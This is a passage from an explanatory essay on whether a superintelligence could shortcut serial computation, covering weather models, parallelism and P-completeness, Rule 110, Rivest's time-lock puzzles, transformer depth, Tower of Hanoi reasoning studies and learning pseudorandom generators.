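Tabatabaei Ghomi therefore shows that an irreducible process can still be predictable in some useful sense. He doesn't show that useful approximations always exist, and for some questions they don't. In his example of a pinball machine, he correctly argues that irreducibility doesn't rule out predicting the ball's position "for all that matters", but chaos can still prevent the prediction.

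As in pinball, a superintelligence could sometimes choose a plan that doesn't need the answer. A spy who can't work out a key could bribe someone who knows it, and a programmer who can't tell whether a program is safe could write a simpler one that is easier to check.

### Forecasting the weather

Weather forecasting shows how useful approximate answers can be. Nobody could follow every molecule in the atmosphere, even with perfect measurements. Physical weather models instead divide the air into boxes, often kilometres wide, and describe each with a few numbers such as temperature, pressure and wind. They then use the laws of physics to calculate how those numbers change over many short steps. This coarse-graining works because forecasters care about rain and wind, not individual molecules.

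Machine-learned models skip many of the remaining steps. A neural network trained on decades of past weather learns to go directly from the state of the atmosphere at one time to its state several hours later. It can then produce a forecast with much less computation than a physical model needs. It still has to use each forecast as the starting point for the next, and part of the work is done before the forecast begins, because the network has to be trained, using records that people compiled with the help of physical models.

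Neither kind of model has to be perfect to be useful. Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates this with two imaginary forecasters who face ten rainy days and predict rain on the same six of them. The bold one is always 90% confident and the cautious one 60%. Both are right equally often, but the cautious forecaster gets a better Brier score, 0.48 against 0.66. She is well calibrated, so a farmer can plan around her probabilities.

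Chaos and computation both limit how far ahead such forecasts can go. Better measurements and models could extend useful forecasts, and forecasters can still give probabilities when they can't say which day it will rain. A superintelligence would probably improve on today's forecasts in all these ways without simulating individual molecules.

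## Whether more processors or trained models can skip the steps

A superintelligence could run on many more processors than today's AI systems and train on much more data. Extra processors help only with work that can run in parallel. Training can do some of the work in advance, as it does for machine-learned weather models, or find a shortcut that people have missed. Neither is sure to help with serial computation, in which each step needs the previous step's result.

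### Sharing out the work

One processor needs 999,999 additions in a row to add up a million numbers. Half a million processors can each add one pair, which leaves 500,000 numbers. Half of the processors then add those in pairs, and after 20 rounds only the total is left. The total number of additions is the same, but those in each round happen at the same time.

The work of computing a distant bit of pi can also be split among many processors. For the nth bit, the BBP formula uses a number of terms proportional to n, but no term depends on another, so Sze could spread his calculation over 1,000 machines. With a processor for every term, the waiting time would grow only slowly with n. Enough processors can therefore compute some facts quickly even when the total work is enormous.

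Cellular automata are harder to speed up. With one processor per cell, computing row 1,000 of Rule 110 takes 1,000 rounds instead of about a million single-cell updates, but the processors still can't start a row until they have finished the one above it.

NC is the class of problems whose work divides extremely well among processors. A problem of size n is in NC if a number of processors bounded by a fixed power of n can solve it in a number of rounds bounded by a fixed power of log n. When n is a million, (log n)² is about 400. Wolfram notes that NC includes multiplication, division and predicting additive automata such as Rule 90.

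Every yes-or-no problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of many in turn. Most researchers believe that P also contains problems outside NC, but nobody has proved it. So the usual evidence that a problem can't be sped up greatly in parallel is that it is P-complete, meaning that it is in P and that a fast parallel method can translate every other problem in P into it. If any P-complete problem were in NC, every problem in P would be too.

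The standard example of a P-complete problem is finding the output of a circuit of logic gates, given its inputs. Each gate can be evaluated only after the gates that feed into it, and nobody knows how to avoid most of this waiting in a deep circuit.

P-completeness would prove that a problem is outside NC only if P and NC were known to differ.

### Predicting Rule 110

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram strongly suspected that neither Rule 30 nor Rule 110 has a fast parallel method, but he knew of no way to establish this. Neary and Woods gave the best available evidence for Rule 110 in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (2006), where they proved that predicting t steps of the rule is P-complete.

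The earlier proof that Rule 110 is universal wasn't enough for this, because translating a problem into Rule 110 could take far longer than solving it. One stage of the proof's construction stored each number as a row of that many marks, so a tape of 50 binary cells could need about a quadrillion marks.

Neary and Woods left out that stage and worked directly with a cyclic tag system, which has a string of 0s and 1s and a circular list of words, one of which is marked. At each step, the system deletes the first symbol of the string. If that symbol was a 1, it adds the marked word to the end of the string. Either way, it then marks the next word in the list. In an example from Neary's *Small universal Turing machines* (2008), the words are 001, 01 and 11, and the string starts as 011, then becomes 11, 101, 0111 and 111.

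Neary proves that such a tag system can imitate t steps of any given Turing machine in O(t² log t) steps. Rule 110 can imitate the tag system efficiently, so it can carry out any calculation in P without an exponential slowdown. Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, conclude that unless P equals NC, a polynomial number of processors cannot predict t steps of Rule 110 in a number of rounds bounded by a power of log t.

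This result doesn't rule out smaller speed-ups, such as a method that computes t steps in √t rounds, which would make a million steps a thousand times faster. The proof also requires a starting row with a special pattern repeated forever on each side of the input, so it doesn't cover Rule 110 growing from a single black cell. No similar proof exists for Rule 30.

### Puzzles designed to take time

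Some people want problems that can't be solved quickly. A bidder might want to seal a bid until an auction closes, or a diarist to keep a diary private for fifty years. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) looked for a way to encrypt such messages so that decrypting them takes a chosen amount of time.

If one computer would take about a year to find a short key by trying every possibility, twelve computers could share the possibilities and find it in about a month. The three cryptographers instead wanted a task that extra computers couldn't speed up, just as two women can't complete a pregnancy in half the time.

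The puzzle uses repeated squaring. Its creator multiplies two large secret primes to get N and chooses a number of steps, t. In a simple version, the solver unlocks a message by finding the remainder when 2^(2^t) is divided by N. To do this, the solver starts with 2 and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder each time.

Suppose N is 77 and t is 10. The ten squarings give these remainders:

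| Squaring | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 4 | 16 | 25 | 9 | 4 | 16 | 25 | 9 | 4 | 16 |

The creator knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can get the answer more quickly:

1. Subtract 1 from each prime and multiply the results, which gives 6 × 10 = 60. By a theorem of Euler, 2⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 77, so multiples of 60 in the exponent make no difference.
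2. Divide the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by 60. The remainder is 4.
3. Work out 2⁴, which is 16.

When the puzzle specifies 80 trillion squarings and N is a few thousand binary digits long, this method takes only a few thousand multiplications. With the same computer and the same puzzle, one person may therefore need years and another a fraction of a second, depending on what each already knows.

The remainders in the example also repeat every four squarings, so a solver who noticed the pattern could stop early. When the primes are large and chosen at random, the cycle is almost certainly far too long for this to help.

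Anyone who factored N could use the creator's method, but Rivest and colleagues note that for large primes, factoring with the methods they knew takes far longer than doing the squarings. They also knew of no way to speed up the squarings much by dividing them among computers. No one has proved that factoring must be this slow or that the squarings can't be divided effectively. A superintelligence might discover a faster way to factor numbers, and a large enough quantum computer could use one that is already known. Without a faster way to factor N or do the squarings, a million copies of a superintelligence would solve the puzzle hardly any sooner than one copy.

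### A 35-year puzzle solved in 20 years

Ron Rivest set a puzzle of this kind in April 1999, when the Laboratory for Computer Science at MIT celebrated its 35th anniversary. Solving the puzzle would open a time capsule, and Rivest wanted this to take 35 years. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, he says he estimated that a 1999 computer could do 3,000 squarings per second. At that speed, the puzzle's 80 trillion squarings would take about 850 years, so the plan depended on computers getting faster. He assumed speeds would rise by 22% a year until 2012 and by 7.5% a year afterwards.

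Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, found the answer on 15 April 2019. Fabrot needed three years and three months, according to *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019). He used an ordinary Intel processor and a free library for arithmetic on long numbers. A team called Cryptophage finished less than a month later, after only two months of computing on a chip configured for squaring.

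The reported times give these approximate speeds:

| | Squarings per second | Time for the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate for 1999 | 3,000 | 850 years |
| Rivest's forecast for 2017 | 56,000 | 45 years |
| Fabrot | 780,000 | 3¼ years |
| Cryptophage | 15 million | 2 months |

Nobody skipped any squarings. In MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Rivest says that the challenge of doing them all "remains unbroken", but that the resources needed for each one fell much more than he had predicted. Software may explain part of the difference, since his estimate was for a program written in Java.

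Fabrot lost little by starting late. On Rivest's assumptions, someone who had started in 1999 and kept upgrading their computer would have completed less than a tenth of the squarings by 2012. For a long serial computation, waiting for a faster machine can be nearly as good as starting at once. MIT has since issued a replacement puzzle, which MIT CSAIL expects will take at least 15 years to solve.

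### Successive steps in a transformer

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens. To produce a token, the network passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many calculations in parallel but needs the output of the layer before it. The number of successive operations per token is therefore limited, however hard the question is.

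A model can perform more steps in sequence by writing out its reasoning. Each token it writes becomes input for the next, so the computation for later tokens can build on earlier results. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers can run up to a million layers in sequence, compared with 100 if it answers immediately with one token.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many important problems need this kind of extra depth, and that more parallel computation alone won't solve them. It compares many easy sudoku puzzles with one hard one. The total work may be the same, but several people can fill in the easy puzzles at once, whereas each blank in the hard one depends on others.

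"The Serial Scaling Hypothesis" calls a problem inherently serial if no network can solve it with width bounded by a power of the problem's size and depth bounded by a power of the logarithm of that size. The paper hypothesizes that predicting cellular automata, predicting colliding particles, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions are inherently serial in general.

A wide enough network could avoid the extra depth by storing every answer. But the state of a Rule 110 cell after 100 steps can depend on 201 starting cells, so a complete table would need 2²⁰¹ entries, or about 3 × 10⁶⁰. Training can't fill in a table that large, so it can help only if the rule has patterns that make most of the table unnecessary.

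The theoretical argument relies mainly on P-completeness. Liu and colleagues write that Rule 110's universality means its steps must be simulated in sequence "without shortcuts". That is too strong, because P-completeness rules out only very large parallel speed-ups, and only if P and NC differ. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument concerns the hardest cases, and that a parallel method might handle most real cases or approximate the result well enough.

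In experiments on four sets of mathematics problems, models that wrote longer chains of reasoning did better than models that spent the same number of tokens on several shorter attempts and took a majority vote. In a simulated task that involved controlling a humanoid body, a network with eight layers of width 256 did better than one with four layers of width 4,096. These results support using more successive steps with current methods, but they don't show that the tasks require those steps, because a better parallel method than voting might exist.

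Successive steps don't always add depth, either. A diffusion model, widely used to generate images, starts from random noise and removes it over many rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that for an answer of fixed size, a well-trained diffusion model built on a network of fixed depth can solve only problems that some network of fixed depth could solve on its own. The rounds converge on the answer, so later rounds change almost nothing.

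They suggest that missing information may explain some errors in generated videos. If a ball rolls behind a wall and hits other balls there, a model that has kept track of every position needs only one more step to predict the next frame, but a model that has lost track must work through every collision since the balls were last visible. As with the time-lock puzzle, the amount of work needed to answer a question can depend heavily on what information a system already has.

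### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles its length.

In 2025 the Tower of Hanoi became the focus of a dispute over whether language models can reason through long tasks. *The Illusion of Thinking* gave this and other puzzles to models that write out their reasoning, and found that their accuracy collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain size. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) adds that past that size the models wrote less instead of more, which some readers interpreted as giving up.

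Critics objected that a model that chooses its tokens partly at random will eventually make a mistake in a long list of moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that removing the randomness didn't prevent the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of attempts with eight discs and failed with nine when its choices were partly random, and it already failed with eight when they weren't. Models also failed at a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves, so the length of the solution is unlikely to explain that failure.

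For the Tower of Hanoi, though, accumulated small errors would fit these results fairly well. Eight discs need 255 moves. If DeepSeek-R1 made each move correctly 99.3% of the time, independently of the others, it would finish about 17% of its attempts. With nine discs, which need 511 moves, its success rate would fall to about 3%. Some causes of such errors would remain even without the random choices.

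*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, which has 32,767 moves. In what the *Comment* calls preliminary tests, the models did this with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The results suggest that the models had learned the method, but writing a program is a different task from carrying out its steps, which another computer would do here.

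In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reported an error-free solution to the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which took 1,048,575 moves. The system, MAKER, gave each move to a separate language-model agent and chose the move by a vote among several answers. Suppose that each answer has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and that the first move to receive three votes wins. The vote then picks a wrong move at most about once in 100 million times, so the chance of any mistake in the whole solution is about 1%. MAKER did more work than a single attempt would have, but voting kept errors rare enough for it to finish a long sequence of moves.

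The puzzle is a poor test of serial computation in any case, because a rule gives each move directly from its step number. If the discs are numbered from 1, the smallest, the number of the disc that moves at step m is one more than the number of zeros at the end of m in binary. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary, which ends in two zeros, so disc 3 moves at step 12.

Each disc also goes round the pegs in a fixed direction, so anyone can find its position from how often it has moved. Suppose 20 discs start on peg A and have to reach peg C. At step 479,806, which *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* uses for a snapshot of the run, disc 2 makes its 119,952nd move. It goes round in the order A, C, B, so after 119,951 moves it is on B, and this move takes it to A.

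Listing all the moves takes over a million steps because the answer is that long, but any single move can be found in a few operations, and a million processors could each find a different one at the same time. MAKER's run is impressive as a test of reliability, but it provides little evidence about problems whose steps must be done in sequence.

### Learning to predict pseudorandom numbers

A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short starting value, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Many such generators have patterns that a trained model could find. A linear congruential generator, for example, multiplies the previous number by a, adds c, and keeps the remainder after dividing by m. With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a seed of 7, it produces 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12.

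These numbers look irregular, but they alternate between odd and even, and their last two binary digits repeat every four numbers. The generator also has a shortcut. Two steps are equivalent to multiplying once by 9 and adding 2, and combining these repeatedly gives jumps of 4, 8, 16 steps and so on.

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on many such sequences. The models could then continue sequences whose values of a and c had not appeared in training. With a fixed m, this worked for m up to 2³², or about 4 billion. The models had learned to factor m and handle the numbers digit by digit, which let them use patterns like the ones above. When m had not appeared in training either, the reported success extended only to 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

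In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained transformers to predict the output of permuted congruential generators, which scramble a hidden number before they output part of it. The models had up to 50 million parameters and trained on up to 5 billion tokens. They could predict new sequences for a modulus m up to 2²², or about 4 million, even when the generator output only one bit at a time. Tao and Barkeshli say that some of these tasks are beyond published attacks.

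Such generators in ordinary use often have 2⁶⁴ or more possible hidden numbers, about 4 trillion times as many as the small versions. Success on the small versions doesn't show that the same training would work on the larger ones.

These models also don't skip ahead. They infer the generator's hidden settings from the earlier numbers, and then predict the next number. According to *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025), a single-layer transformer can simulate a linear congruential generator one number at a time, so the individual steps are easy. Training mainly replaces the work of discovering the rule.

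### What looks random depends on the observer

Cryptographers want generators that no model could learn to predict with any practical amount of training. They call a generator secure if no polynomial-time method can predict its next bit more than negligibly better than guessing. Most believe secure generators exist, but this too is unproved. One candidate, the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, uses the same repeated squaring as the time-lock puzzle. Someone who knows the factors of N can jump straight to any bit, while the sequence seems random to everyone else.

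Standard measures of information don't capture this difference. A secure generator can print a billion bits from a short seed, yet those bits have low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program produces them all. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) therefore measure information relative to an observer with limited computing power. They divide it into what the observer can't predict and the structure the observer can learn, which they call epiplexity. Among the models that run within the computing limit, they look for the one that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. Epiplexity is the length of the model's part of that description.

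A string that repeats 01 has little of either kind of information. A secure generator's output is almost entirely unpredictable to an observer without the seed, so that observer can learn almost nothing from it. The Game of Life can contain a lot of structure for an observer who can't run every step, because learning how gliders and other objects move helps that observer predict what will happen. An observer with unlimited computing power wouldn't need to know about gliders and could just run the rule.

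On this account, computation can give a limited mind new information even if nothing new comes from outside. AlphaZero, which beat Stockfish at chess, learned by playing against itself, using only the rules. Finzi and colleagues point out that by the standard measures of information it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the training method are both short. But nobody could have played as well as AlphaZero just by reading the rules and the training method.

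Epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is useful for a particular task. It must also be recalculated for each observer, because a larger mind might find patterns in data that seems random to people. Even with more computing power, that mind couldn't read the message sealed in a time-lock puzzle until it had found the factors or finished the squarings.
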